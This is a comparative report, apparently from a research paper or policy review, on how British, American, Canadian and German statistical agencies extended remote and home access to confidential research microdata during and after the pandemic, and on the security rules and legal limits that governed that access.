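Home access did not help researchers abroad, because SecureLab normally accepted connections only from within the UK. For them, the UK Data Service was working on an arrangement with GESIS, a German social science institute that runs its own secure data centre. Each would install a terminal for the other's data in its own safe room, so that a researcher in Germany could analyse British records under supervision without travelling to Britain, and vice versa.

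Both safe rooms closed in March 2020. *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects* (Wiltshire, Voronin and Lichtwardt, 2022) reports that the rooms stayed closed until early 2022, when staff and visitors could enter to test the link. Even then, infections among key people forced the team to cancel some planned dates. The technical tests took place on 25 January and 2 February.

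On 1 April two researchers tried the link with real projects. Silvia Avram, at the University of Essex, used the British room to study wage growth in a German social survey. Simon Parker, of the German Cancer Research Centre, used the German room to look for regional differences in vaccine hesitancy among people in three British birth cohort studies. Both completed some analysis and submitted results for checking. The problems were minor. Parker had to change the language settings to type a backslash and restart the system after lunch.

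At the time of the test, both rooms were still closed to ordinary visitors. People had to be in both buildings to install and test the link, and its users would have to sit in one of them. The pandemic delayed remote access for this group because the link ran from one supervised room to another.

### The UK Data Service's rules in 2026

The UK Data Service still treats the office as the normal place to use SecureLab. Its *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) allows home access only to researchers who have applied and received permission. Researchers can also use the service's safe room in Colchester, a SafePod or, if they are abroad, a secure access point at a partner institution.

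The service still called home access temporary in November 2023, but has since dropped the label and tightened the procedure. Ife and Clarke (2025), in *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data*, explain that researchers must first ask whether their project is eligible. Each team member who wants to work from home then completes a separate form, and some datasets require technical checks on the computer and network. Staff now screen the forms, and researchers must wait for confirmation before connecting.

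The equipment rules have changed too. The 2021 conditions required a secure home computer but did not say who had to own it. Researchers must now use one that their institution owns and manages. They can connect it to SecureLab through the institution's VPN, so they no longer have to go through the office machine.

Special Licence users can check a public list to see whether their datasets are eligible for use at home. To get permission, they must sign an appendix to their user agreement and describe their home arrangements in the project application. Without permission, they may use the data only at their declared work address.

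The service records everything researchers do inside SecureLab and reserves the right to enter the premises where they use the data, which, taken literally, includes their homes. Penalties range from retraining to loss of research funding and, in the most serious cases, prosecution. Permission to work on one project at home does not extend to any other, and Ife and Clarke remind researchers not to open their other SecureLab projects there.

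## United States: the Census Bureau's pilot for work at home

British data services relied on universities to take responsibility for researchers who worked at home. The US Census Bureau already had more direct authority over its researchers, because anyone who wants to analyse its confidential records must first take on the legal status of Bureau staff.

### Unpaid employees in university rooms

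Title 13, the federal law that protects census and survey answers, lets only Bureau employees see the records, and only for work that benefits the Bureau's own programmes. Outside researchers therefore apply for Special Sworn Status, which makes them temporary unpaid employees. Gray (2020), the executive director of the Boston centre, explains in *Restricted Access US Census Data and the Federal Statistical RDC Program* that the Bureau first used the status for statisticians who helped design its surveys and later extended it to academics with their own research questions.

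Applicants go through much the same security review as the Bureau's ordinary staff, including an interview. They must belong to a US institution, so that US law can be enforced against them, and must have lived in the country for three of the past five years. The review can take three months or more, in addition to the six to twelve months or longer that Gray allowed for writing a proposal and getting it approved. The proposal must show how the Bureau will benefit, for example by better understanding errors in its data.

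A sworn researcher who discloses confidential information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, the same penalties as a regular employee. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life, according to *The Researcher Handbook* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

Researchers work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, safe rooms that the Bureau runs mostly inside universities and Federal Reserve Banks. They had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters until January 1994, when the Bureau opened a room in its Boston regional office with the National Bureau of Economic Research as its local partner. Many more rooms followed, and other federal agencies later began offering their data through them.

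The Bureau supplies the data and the computer system. The host institution provides the space and a director, and reimburses the Bureau for an administrator. The administrator is a Bureau employee who works on site and helps researchers with everything from proposals to output checking. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (America's DataHub, 2023) adds that nearby institutions can share a centre by paying dues. Gray estimates that in 2020 the list price for a researcher from outside such a partnership was about $20,000 a year.

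The rooms have intrusion alarms, badge readers and security cameras. Each researcher must scan a badge to enter, even when following someone through the door, and must not let anyone else in, even a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Researchers may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick, or take out handwritten notes of unchecked results. Until staff have checked a result, researchers may not even tell a colleague outside whether an estimate is positive or negative.

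### A remote connection behind a locked door

The Bureau keeps the records on servers at its computer centre in Bowie, Maryland, according to *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* (U.S. Census Bureau). The terminals in the research data centres are thin clients, computers without hard drives that only open a remote desktop. The Census Bureau's handbook states that no research data centre holds any data files covered by Title 13 or by Title 26, the federal tax code. An economist in Boston was therefore already using the data remotely, but had to do so from a locked room.

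This made the move home technically simple. A researcher with permission opens the same virtual desktop from a personal computer. The Bureau mainly had to decide whether it could give up the control it had in the room over who sat at the screen and what they had with them.

That control depends only partly on human supervision. Most researchers may use their centre outside business hours, including on holidays, though the handbook warns them to expect little or no support at those times. A researcher who goes in on a Sunday may be alone, with a badge reader, an alarm and cameras to enforce the rules, whereas in the German guest rooms a member of staff stayed for the whole visit. Working at home still meant doing without those devices, but it did not always mean losing a supervisor, because there was not always one in the room.

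### How the pilot grew

Work in the centres stopped when they closed in spring 2020. The University of Michigan's centre paused every project, so the closure did not use up the projects' allotted time. In June the Central Plains Research Data Center (2020), in Nebraska, told researchers that the Bureau was eager to speed up its evaluation of proposals connected to COVID-19.

Late that month the Bureau expanded a pilot of home access, which it called virtual access. According to *Virtual Access during COVID* (WiscRDC), a notice from the University of Wisconsin's centre, researchers with an existing project could open it from outside the centre if they met certain criteria and the agency responsible for the data agreed. They had to work under the same physical restrictions as in the centre, take additional training and accept random audits.

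The Bureau was evidently running the pilot before this expansion, but its public accounts give no start date. In *Standard Application Process Pilot*, a Bureau report based on meetings between September and November 2020, Madray says only that the pilot had begun "recently". If the Bureau started it before March, it had judged home access acceptable for at least some researchers without the pressure of an emergency, but if the pilot began in the weeks after the rooms closed, it was an emergency measure like those in Britain.

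The Census Bureau chose projects for home access mainly by the legal status of their data, whereas ONS had ranked projects by importance and urgency. The Bureau also favoured COVID-19 research, making some new projects on the subject eligible. According to *COVID Research and other Data Updates* (WiscRDC), it was working to open home access to projects that used only Title 13 data, most of which it had collected itself. It was also talking to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration, but Wisconsin's centre warned that the Bureau had no guarantee they would agree.

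By mid-December the IRS had still not agreed. The centre at the University of Colorado Boulder listed projects with IRS data as ineligible, along with projects that used data from four other agencies (RMRDC 2020). This seriously limited economists who study firms, because the Bureau's business data are based on tax returns, as Gray notes, and the IRS has to approve their use. Many of them probably had to wait until they could return to a centre.

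Centres reopened at different times, and Michigan's opened in a limited capacity on 28 July 2020, according to *limited lab access during covid19 pandemic* (Michigan RDC, 2020). The head of each project had to ask the centre to reactivate the project, and researchers had to complete training before returning. Home access continued for projects that qualified.

By December the Central Plains Research Data Center was taking researchers by appointment. It scheduled visits so that no two people, including staff, were in the room within twelve hours of each other, which limited the room to one or two people a day. It also tried to leave each terminal unused for a week between researchers. The centre had moved as many projects as possible to home access, and invited researchers to get in touch if they thought it had missed theirs.

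People who had never worked in a centre were harder to accommodate. In late 2020 the Bureau announced that it was developing a way for newcomers to qualify if they used only Title 13 data. Bondurant (2022), the Bureau's administrator in Dallas, describes the procedure in *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC)*. Newcomers started their project in the physical room, attended an extra orientation and did the remaining work at home, where they had to "simulate the security requirements" of the centre. Projects with federal tax information were still excluded in March 2022, two years after the rooms closed.

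The pilot lasted much longer than the closures. In June 2023, America's DataHub still described the Bureau as piloting virtual access. By April 2025, the Bureau's public rules no longer called virtual access a pilot, and the Bureau allowed it for most of its datasets that include tax information. Data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, ineligible in 2020, had also become eligible.

It is not clear how many people have used home access. Castro (2024), in *Unlocking New Insights through Restricted Microdata*, reports that the centres had 373 active projects in 2020, 476 in 2021 and 572 in 2023, and more than 1,200 active researchers by October 2024. He does not count home users separately. Home access may have helped the network grow, but the number of projects had already doubled between 2014 and 2019. The Bureau was also opening new centres and speeding up pandemic research, and projects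 that paused in 2020 would have stayed open longer.

The Bureau appears not to have published an evaluation of the pilot either. Its decision to keep home access and extend it to tax data suggests that both it and the IRS were satisfied. But outsiders cannot tell how many audits the Bureau carried out, how many workspaces failed, or whether anyone lost permission.

### What stands in for the room

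A researcher must already have an approved project and Special Sworn Status before applying to work at home. The remaining conditions come mainly from *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* (U.S. Census Bureau), which the Bureau last revised in April 2025. The Bureau does not match its rules to the features of the room that they replace, but most of the matches are fairly clear:

| Rule for home access | What it replaces in the centre |
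|---|---|
| Newcomers collect a badge in person, attend an orientation and begin their first project in a centre | Staff know who the researcher is and can see how they work |
| The researcher designates one workspace at home, which needs approval | A separate room at a known address |
| After a move, access stops until the new workspace has approval | The fixed location of the room |
| The centre's administrator inspects the workspace by video at least once a year | Cameras, badge readers and the administrator's presence |
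| Phones, tablets and other computers stay out of the workspace | Limits on the devices that researchers bring in and use |
| The researcher cannot use the internet while connected | A network with no link to the internet |
| The researcher completes training and an assessment of the rules | An administrator close at hand to answer questions and correct mistakes |
| The researcher signs an agreement that vouches for the workspace and accepts the penalties | A room that the host equips to the Bureau's specifications |

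Requiring newcomers to start in a centre is probably the most effective of these rules, because a member of staff meets them in person and the administrator can notice careless habits before they work alone. The Bureau does not say how long they must work in the centre first.

The video inspection is a much weaker substitute, because it shows the workspace on a single day, whereas cameras in a centre can record every visit. An inspector can see that a desk faces a window or that the room has no door, but not who sits beside the researcher the next evening. The random audits of 2020 would have been harder to prepare for. The current rules require an inspection at least once a year but don't specify whether it is unannounced. Even so, the Bureau looks inside the home, which few of the British arrangements provided for.

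The Bureau's phone rules are stricter at home than in its centres. Researchers may keep a phone with them in a centre, and the handbook even allows them to play music saved on it, but at home they must keep the phone out of the workspace. The Bureau gives no reason. A possible reason is that a camera in the centre might catch someone photographing the screen, whereas there is no camera at home, which also makes the ban hard to enforce.

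The Bureau lets researchers connect from their own computers, whereas ONS requires a machine supplied by the employer. This gives up part of the protection that the thin clients offered, because malicious software could store images of the screen on a personal computer's hard drive, and an annual check of the room would not detect it.

These rules also limit who benefits. Most users of the centres are academics at research-intensive universities that host a centre or are close to one, according to America's DataHub. Home access saves them the journey, but a researcher in New Mexico, which had no centre in 2022, would still have had to travel to another state to get started. Anyone whose institution is not a partner must also make an arrangement with a partner institution, for example by paying for a seat, even if they plan to do most of their work at their own desk.

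### Why some agencies refuse

The Census Bureau runs the system, but each agency that supplies data decides whether researchers may use them at home. The table combines the Bureau's list of decisions with the other forms of remote access that appear in *Access Modality* (NSF), a guide from the National Science Foundation:

| Agency | Home access through the Census Bureau's system | Agency's own remote service |
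|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau and IRS | Yes, for most datasets | IRS: on a laptop that the IRS issues and configures |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Yes | From the researcher's home |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | Yes | From an approved computer on a private internet connection |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | No | From a designated place at the researcher's institution |
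| National Center for Health Statistics | No | From the employer's site |
| Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | No | None listed |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | No | None listed |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | No | None listed |
| Federal Reserve Board, Microeconomic Surveys Unit | No | None listed |

The Census Bureau gives no reasons for the refusals. Three of the six agencies deal with health and may consider their records too sensitive. Sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because researchers can now use many tax records at home, and few kinds of information are more closely guarded.

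The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics both allow remote access through virtual data enclaves, their name for remote desktops, but they tie it to the workplace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics requires researchers to connect from a fixed network address that belongs to their institution. If the institution cannot link that address to one location, the researcher must use a desktop computer that stays in an approved place. For its most restricted data, the agency also requires a locked room that only authorised people can enter, much as Statistics Netherlands did before 2017. Even within the Census network, researchers on Bureau of Labor Statistics projects need written permission to visit a different centre.

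The National Center for Health Statistics has explained its thinking in more detail, though about its own enclave rather than its refusal to allow home access through the Census Bureau. Neil Russell, who directed its research data centre, called the agency "fairly conservative", as reported in *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave* (FedScoop), but he wanted to reach researchers who could not afford to travel to a data centre. The enclave blocks downloading, copying, printing and emailing, and staff inspect the place of work by video. Researchers, and in some cases their employers, sign an agreement that specifies where they will work.

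Russell acknowledged that the agency could not stop a researcher from photographing results before staff had checked them. He had seen journal articles based on restricted data whose source the agency could not trace, and said, "we know it happens". An offender would lose access, and the agency would inform the employer. The enclave was not yet open to outside researchers, so those articles must have come from other forms of access, and the older arrangements should not be assumed to prevent every leak.

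The rules for the two routes to health data seem inconsistent. The health agency planned its enclave so that users would not need a background investigation. Someone without one could therefore analyse restricted health records at an employer's office, while a sworn researcher who has passed one is not allowed to open health records at home through the Census Bureau. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the two systems might not offer the same files. The difference is considerable for people who are not US citizens. They are not allowed to use the health agency's enclave, and the agency directs them to the Census Bureau's centres, where they have to work on site.

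As in Britain, a project qualifies for home access only if every one of its datasets does, so one agency's refusal also blocks home access to the project's data from other owners. The Bureau does not explain the rule, but as at ONS, the likely reason is that a project keeps all its data in one shared space.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who lose their jobs become ill more often. She links the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to a restricted file from the National Center for Health Statistics. The survey may be eligible for home access, but the health file is not, so she has to do all the work in a centre. Removing the health file from the project space before working at home would not be enough, because the linked file would still contain health information.

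Even when the data are eligible, the Bureau may approve some members of a team and refuse others. The Bureau and the agencies concerned make the final decision.

### The position in 2026

The February 2026 edition of the Census Bureau's handbook covers home access in one short paragraph, which says it is available to "some researchers, for some projects" and refers readers to the April 2025 rules. In the summer, the Bureau invited comments until 8 September on how it and the Bureau of Economic Analysis collect the information they need to enforce their security requirements. They collect it after an agency has approved an application. The summary in *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (The Census Project) mentions no change to who may work at home or on what conditions.

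The Bureau has meanwhile kept opening centres. It had 30 when Madray wrote her report on the 2020 meetings, and 37 by February 2026, according to *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (U.S. Census Bureau). ONS, by contrast, closed its London room in the year it made home access permanent. In the American network, newcomers still need the rooms, as does everyone whose project includes data from an agency that refuses home access.

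## Canada: loaned laptops, submitted code and a virtual research data centre

Statistics Canada, like the US Census Bureau, brings outside researchers under the law that binds its own staff. The researchers pass a background check that includes fingerprinting and a credit report, swear an oath of secrecy and become "deemed employees". In early 2020, academics with this status worked in research data centres, which in Canada are safe rooms on university campuses. Statistics Canada provides the data and the analysts who support researchers and check their output. It partners with the Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN), a consortium of universities based at McMaster University in Ontario.

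All the centres closed in mid-March 2020. The first reopened by the end of May and most of the others by October, according to Statistics Canada's *Microdata Access Division Newsletter* (2020). But distancing rules limited how many people could use a centre at once, and restrictions continued through 2021.

While the centres were closed, Statistics Canada offered researchers a few temporary ways to keep working. Academics did not get regular home access until 2025, when a separate system that had taken years to build began to open.

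### Working while the rooms were closed

Researchers contributing to the COVID-19 response, for instance by informing public programmes, could access detailed data remotely on a Statistics Canada laptop. Fifteen people took part: six from the University of British Columbia, four each from McGill and Toronto, and one from Western University. Because the agency supplied the laptops, it controlled their software and security settings, which ONS left to the researcher's employer. But it also had to find and set up a laptop for every user, which would have made the scheme hard to expand.

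Statistics Canada also reports that it approved remote access for four projects during the closures, all related to COVID-19. These were probably the laptop users' projects, because the purpose, period and type of access match. The agency does not connect the two figures, but adding them could count the same access twice.

The second measure was remote execution. The agency gave researchers dummy files to test their code on, and its analysts then ran the code on the real data. Only researchers with an active project on the 2016 census or the Canadian Community Health Survey could apply, and they had to write their code in Stata or SAS. The agency received 33 requests and chose 10 projects.

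Those 10 projects could continue serious statistical work, including models too complex for a simple table. But a researcher who got a strange result could not check the records to see whether a coding error or a few unusual households had caused it. Each run also took an analyst's time, which may be why the agency accepted fewer than a third of requests. The service continued after the centres reopened because there were not enough seats for everyone.

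The third measure was free use of Real Time Remote Access, an existing subscription service that runs users' SAS programs automatically on data they cannot see. Statistics Canada opened accounts for 25 researchers from the centres, who produced 1,020 tables. The service suited questions such as how employment had changed by age and province. It was much less useful to someone halfway through a paper based on a statistical model, and it covered only the files the agency had prepared for it, such as the Labour Force Survey and the Canadian Income Survey. The agency offered free accounts until October 2020 and later extended the offer to March 2022.

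All three measures were small. According to Statistics Canada's planning documents, the university centres and their federal equivalents together normally have about 1,000 users a year. The three measures together reached fewer than a tenth of that number, even if each of the 10 projects had several members. This may be partly because the rooms reopened fairly soon, so many researchers could wait.

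### A data lab planned before the pandemic

Statistics Canada was working towards remote access before the pandemic. In 2017 it adopted a plan to modernise its services that included new ways to access microdata. The idea of a Virtual Data Lab followed in 2018, according to the winter edition of the agency's *Data Access Division Newsletter* (2021). In March 2019 Statistics Canada began building a prototype with the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, the federal housing agency.

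The housing agency's researchers started in a certified room at their Ottawa headquarters, with a plan to let approved staff later use other authorised workspaces in the building. The researchers used encrypted devices from Statistics Canada to open a remote desktop on its servers. Statistics Canada later wrote that this prototype had paved the way for remote research on the Canada Emergency Response Benefit, a payment to people who lost income during the pandemic, so the laptops of 2020 probably worked in much the same way.

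The plan for the lab included detailed rules on where people could work. Staff answer a short questionnaire about each file, which produces a confidentiality score from 0 to 9. Users have an accreditation level from 0 to 4, and level 0 gives no access at all. Statistics Canada's *Formative Evaluation of Microdata Access* (2020) describes how the two combine:

| File's score | Users at level 1 | Users at level 2 | Users at levels 3 and 4 |
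|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Certified room | Open office | Open office |
| 5 | Certified room | Closed office | Open office |
| 6 or 7 | Certified room | Closed office | Closed office |
| 8 | Certified room | Certified room | Certified room |
| 9 | Statistics Canada headquarters | Statistics Canada headquarters | Statistics Canada headquarters |

An open office is a floor of cubicles, and a closed office is a personal office or a conference room. A project gets the score of its most sensitive file, much as an ONS project gets the level of its most restricted dataset.

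The Five Safes framework does not specify how much extra trust in a researcher should make up for a weaker setting, but Statistics Canada set definite rules. Moving from level 1 to level 2 accreditation lets a user open most files outside the certified room. Moving from level 2 to level 3 makes a difference only for files with a score of 5, which the user can then open among the cubicles. No level of accreditation lets a user open a file with a score of 8 outside the certified room. The evaluation does not explain why the agency chose these limits, so they remain a matter of judgement, but a researcher who disagrees can see what the agency decided.

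At that stage, the agency was planning for employees of partner organisations who would work on their employers' premises, and the table does not mention homes.

### What the evaluators found

Statistics Canada's internal evaluators published their report on the lab in December 2020, but they had finished collecting evidence before the pandemic. Their findings therefore reflect their concerns about remote access in normal times.

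They found that the project team had identified its main risks and was managing them, but criticised its contingency planning. The lab depended on a new application portal and new software for managing clients, and the team had no fallback if either arrived late or did not work as intended. Many timelines were vague or missing, including the date when researchers could use their own computers. It was also unclear which decisions belonged to the project team and which to the division that ran data access.

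Output checking was another weakness. Users called it "clunky" and complained that staff followed different procedures and datasets had different rules. The evaluators thought improvements might take one to two years or more, and recommended a standard procedure in the meantime. Inconsistent checking matters more once staff can't see researchers working, because the agency then relies more on its remaining controls.

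The evaluators interviewed only Statistics Canada staff. They took users' views from earlier consultations with 68 people, of whom 53 worked for the federal government and only five were academics. They did not test the lab's security or estimate the chance of a leak, although they noted that the agency had reviewed privacy and security separately. Their report provides good evidence about how well the agency was managing the project, but little about whether home access is safe.

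Managers accepted both of the evaluators' recommendations, on contingency plans and on responsibilities, and promised the changes by October 2021.

### Sharing the risk with other organisations

During 2020 the agency obtained approval to store confidential data in the cloud, on computers rented from an outside company. In July it tested this by giving five people working on an opioid project access to non-confidential data. In September it began a trial in which five accredited researchers used confidential data of low sensitivity.

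The Virtual Data Lab went into full operation in late 2021. The first three organisations to move from the trials to the full service were the housing agency, the Public Health Agency of Canada and British Columbia's education ministry. Researchers at four universities had also taken part in trials, but Statistics Canada intended the lab mainly for governments and other partner organisations.

*Modernizing Access to Statistics Canada's Microdata Files*, a paper for a 2023 statistics conference, describes the lab's approach as shared risk. Each organisation signs an agreement and helps oversee its own users, while data that Statistics Canada considers too sensitive stay on its premises. ONS had a similar arrangement with universities, but the Canadian partners did more of the daily supervision. In a related scheme, provincial ministries provided secure rooms for their own researchers and appointed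 "data custodians" to monitor them. The Bank of Canada prepared a room with eight workstations, which would be monitored virtually.

The pandemic's effect on the timetable is hard to judge. In an update to the evaluation, Statistics Canada describes the COVID-19 work as a way to accelerate the project. But the original business case set a target of March 2021 for increasing the number of people with virtual access, and the lab did not officially open until months later. The pandemic gave the team practice with remote users, but it probably also took staff away from the main project.

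### The virtual research data centre arrives late

Academics were to get a separate system, the virtual Research Data Centre. It uses the same central data store and the same method of identifying outside users as the Virtual Data Lab. Researchers connect to it both from the campus rooms and from elsewhere, so it replaced the whole network's computing system as well as adding home access.

The opening date was pushed back repeatedly. The summer 2021 edition of Statistics Canada's *Data Access Division Newsletter* described plans for a trial at McMaster, followed by a gradual move of the other centres from spring 2022. By the end of 2021, pandemic shortages had delayed some key components. A year later, CRDCN's *L'importance des données au cœur de la question* (2022) said that the launch was imminent. CRDCN's *About the virtual Research Data Centre (vRDC)* later gave mid-2024 as the expected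 completion date, and a revised version of the page changed this to autumn 2024.

Researchers at McMaster were collecting their login details in May 2025, according to McMaster RDC's *RDC News* (2025). That was about three years after the first planned rollout date and five years after the rooms closed. Other universities followed in stages. At the end of March 2026, the University of Toronto was still asking researchers to book a time to pick up their login details.

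Component shortages explain the first delay but probably not all the later ones. In their December 2020 report, the evaluators warned that the Virtual Data Lab depended on several other teams and had no plan for late delivery. The virtual centre was a larger project with the same kind of dependence, since it needed changes at every campus as well as new central equipment. It is not known whether that dependence delayed it.

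ONS already had a remote desktop in 2020, but it needed data owners' permission to let researchers use it from home. Statistics Canada controlled access to most of the data its researchers wanted and could set one policy for the whole collection, but it had no comparable system for academics. A remote connection through its loaned laptops worked for 15 people, but the network had more than 2,000 researchers.

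### Which datasets researchers can use at home

About 80% of the datasets are eligible for remote access from an office or home. Statistics Canada classifies the other 20% as highly sensitive, and researchers can use them only in a physical centre. The centres offer a little over 200 datasets, so roughly 160 are eligible and 40 are not.

The classification depends on disclosure risk, meaning how easily someone could work out whom a record describes, and on the sensitivity of the content, meaning how much harm or embarrassment the information could cause if they did.

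CRDCN does not name any dataset as eligible or ineligible for remote access, but two from the centres' collection illustrate the reasoning. The National Travel Survey asks Canadian residents about their trips. Few people would be harmed if a neighbour learned that they had spent a weekend in Halifax, and many others took similar trips, so it would probably be eligible. The Canadian Health Measures Survey includes measurements from people's blood and urine, and one version links these to hospital stays, cancer diagnoses and deaths. This information is intimate, and a rare cancer combined with the date of a hospital stay might identify someone, so researchers would probably still have to use the linked version in a physical centre.

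Other cases are less obvious. An innovation survey contains nothing intimate, but anyone in the industry might recognise the largest firm. A survey on cannabis use covers private behaviour, but respondents may be very hard to identify if the data give only broad regions and age groups. CRDCN does not explain how Statistics Canada weighs the two factors in such cases.

A dataset's rating can also change if the agency removes some of the detail. In 2021 Statistics Canada was considering a trial with the Canadian Institute for Health Information that might give staff experience in making less sensitive versions of health files. Researchers could then use more data at home but might lose the detail they wanted from the confidential files.

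The 80% figure is a share of datasets. The share of projects that can be done from home may be quite different, because a project that needs even one highly sensitive file must be done on site. If researchers chose files at random, a project with two files would have a 64% chance of being eligible for remote access, and one with three would have about a 51% chance. In practice, many projects use a single survey, while those that link health, tax or school records are probably more likely to need a highly sensitive file.

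### The conditions for working remotely

Under CRDCN's current policy, remote access is open only to employees and students of an institution that has signed an agreement with the network. Each institution appoints a staff member, the Data Access Liaison, to handle data access. Researchers provide their own computer and log in with a code from a phone app. Toronto also requires them to attend a training session, sign an attestation and submit a form about where they will work.

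Much of the detailed guidance is on a password-protected CRDCN dashboard, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone inspects the workspace, as the US Census Bureau does by video.

The Canadian rules are unusually relaxed about sharing results with colleagues. A new project normally has no more than three people with a login, because each login adds to the licensing costs, but it can have any number of "viewers", who are deemed employees but cannot open the data themselves. Viewers may sit beside a project member and look at intermediate results, either in a centre or in an authorised workspace, according to CRDCN. They may also discuss protected information with the project member over the phone. The American centres forbid such conversations about unchecked results.

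This makes collaboration much easier, for example between a supervisor and a student. But the agency would find it harder to recognise an unauthorised person at the screen, because a second person there is not necessarily a breach.

Academics from other institutions can still apply, but they must work in a physical centre. They pay 2,260 Canadian dollars to set up a project and 6,117 dollars for each year, including the first, whereas the network or the university covers the cost for most academics at member institutions. In March 2026 the network listed eight affiliated institutions that had not yet signed the agreement, including Concordia University in Montreal. It planned to invite them to join, and warned that those that declined would pay the outsiders' fees. ONS also requires an agreement from the researcher's employer, but the Canadian agreement helps to fund the network as well as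 protect the data.

### The rooms in 2026

By 24 March 2026, 35 institutions had signed. CRDCN has more than 2,500 researchers on 33 campuses, according to its own profile, but does not publish how many work remotely. Toronto Metropolitan University's *TMU Research Data Centre* says many researchers are eligible to work from a campus or home office. The others have to use a room at the nearby University of Toronto. The network's membership does not measure the effect of home access, because CRDCN was already reporting more than 2,500 researchers before the virtual centre opened.

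The network kept investing in physical centres while it built the virtual one. A new centre opened at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus in July 2021. McGill and Concordia opened a new shared facility in February 2022, when the country had 33 centres, according to McGill Health e-News' *A wealth of research data ready for mining*. The University of Victoria's branch became a centre in its own right in 2023, according to the university's *About the Centre*.

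Some sites have since closed. University of Calgary's *Statistics Canada RDC @ UofC* reports that a satellite room there closed in March 2025 but gives no reason. Regina's original centre closed that July, but only because it was moving to a new room on campus. University of Regina's *Regina RDC Newsletter* (2025) lists opening hours on only one day a week for that September, while builders were finishing the new room.

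Opening hours have changed more clearly than the number of rooms. CRDCN had expected the virtual system to allow longer or more flexible hours in the centres, but McMaster ended its evening and Saturday hours in July 2026 because of cutbacks at Statistics Canada, according to McMaster RDC's *RDC News* (2026). The shorter hours matter most to people who work with highly sensitive files, because they cannot make up the lost time at home.

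Staff now divide their time between the two groups of researchers. In December 2024 CRDCN expected the virtual system to give researchers more frequent help from analysts, both remotely and in the rooms (*FAQ on Staffing for ADs*, 2024). In autumn 2026 York University's centre was normally open four days a week, with analysts there in person on two days and giving remote support on the other two (York University, *Statistics Canada Research Data Centre*). On a remote-support day, such as Tuesday, visiting researchers still work in a secure room but have to contact an analyst remotely for help.

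## Germany: closed guest workstations and a legal bar on remote access

The German statistical offices did not offer remote desktop access in 2020 or 2021. Federal law limited where researchers could view detailed records, so the offices could not make exceptions even for urgent projects. Agencies in Britain, the United States and Canada let at least some researchers view confidential records from outside a safe room. The German offices' remote desktop entered regular service on 1 January 2025, according to *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland* (vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues, 2026). It offers less detailed data than the safe rooms, and researchers may use it only on their institution's premises.

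### What researchers could still do

The German Data Forum (RatSWD) is an independent council that advises the federal and state governments on research data. Half its members represent researchers and half represent the bodies that produce the data. It also accredits research data centres, of which there were 39 at the end of 2020.

Twenty-nine of these centres had guest workstations, the German name for terminals in a safe room. RatSWD found in its activity report for 2020 that 27 of the 29 had closed their workstations for part of the year. The three centres that also ran workstations at other institutions closed those too. Reopening depended on local infection rates and on each institution's rules for protecting its staff, and the rooms that reopened often had fewer places.

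Some centres offered remote execution as a stopgap. The number of centres with remote processing (remote execution or remote desktops) rose from 14 in 2019 to 17 in 2020. Only one of the five newly accredited centres had it, so at least two established centres must have added it. RatSWD counted centres rather than visits or submitted programs, so its figures do not measure how much work moved out of the rooms and how much stopped.

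Users of the employment data were better placed than most, because since 2015 the research data centre at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) had run JoSuA, a web application to which researchers can upload their code from anywhere. In one mode, a script checks the results and JoSuA displays them as preview images, which the researcher may read but not copy, photograph or pass on. Staff check by hand only what the researcher wants to publish. JoSuA had automated most of the work that Statistics Canada's analysts did by hand in 2020, but its users could not look at the records.

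Researchers could also download scientific use files, which contain less detail than the data in the safe rooms. Contracts often limited the use of these files to the researcher's institution, so some centres temporarily allowed researchers to use them at home. Two research institutes, one for educational careers and one for higher education, already had remote desktops for their own surveys. The law that kept the statistical offices from offering remote access does not cover such surveys.

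RatSWD concluded that the core business of most centres had continued without restrictions. That is plausible for the network as a whole, because 30 centres offered downloads and many specialise in surveys, but it describes official statistics poorly. In October 2021, RatSWD wrote in *Datenbasierte Forschung in Deutschland stärken* that researchers could still access most official data only on site or by remote execution, and that the pandemic had made visits harder.

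### Why showing a record counts as transmitting it

German law distinguishes two degrees of anonymity. Formally anonymous data omit names, addresses and details used only to run the survey, but keep everything else, including exact occupations and small regions. They correspond roughly to what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation calls pseudonymised data. Someone could still identify a person or firm from factually anonymous data, but only with a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

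The statistical offices' position follows from section 16(6) of the Federal Statistical Act, in four steps:

1. The offices may transmit individual records to universities and other independent research institutions if the records are factually anonymous.
2. They may give researchers access to formally anonymous records only within specially secured areas, and only with effective precautions to keep the records confidential.
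3. Under the prevailing legal view, letting someone look at a record amounts to transmitting it. A remote desktop puts an image of the record on the researcher's screen, so it counts as transmission even though the file never leaves the server.
4. An ordinary university office is not a specially secured area, so the offices may show only factually anonymous records there.

The third step is decisive because a remote desktop would transmit nothing if only sending a file counted as transmission. Other countries' agencies emphasised that the data stay on the server, but under German law this does not settle whether data have been transmitted.

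Visitors to IAB's supervised guest room in Michigan already worked on records held in Nuremberg, so distance alone is not the obstacle. The statistical offices lack permission to show the same detail outside specially secured premises.

The law might still permit remote access, because a secured "area" could be a set of controls rather than a physical room. A 2023 legal commentary by Kühling and Sauerborn, discussed by vom Berge and colleagues, leaves this in doubt. The remote connection would at least have to be functionally equivalent to being there in person. Reproducing the supervision of a guest room at a researcher's desk would probably require constant surveillance. Vom Berge and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of a remote desktop and go well beyond normal practice elsewhere in Europe.

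The US Census Bureau accepts substitutes that are clearly weaker than the controls in its centres. If a German statistical office did the same, it would be relying on an unconfirmed interpretation of the Act.

### Employment data and social law

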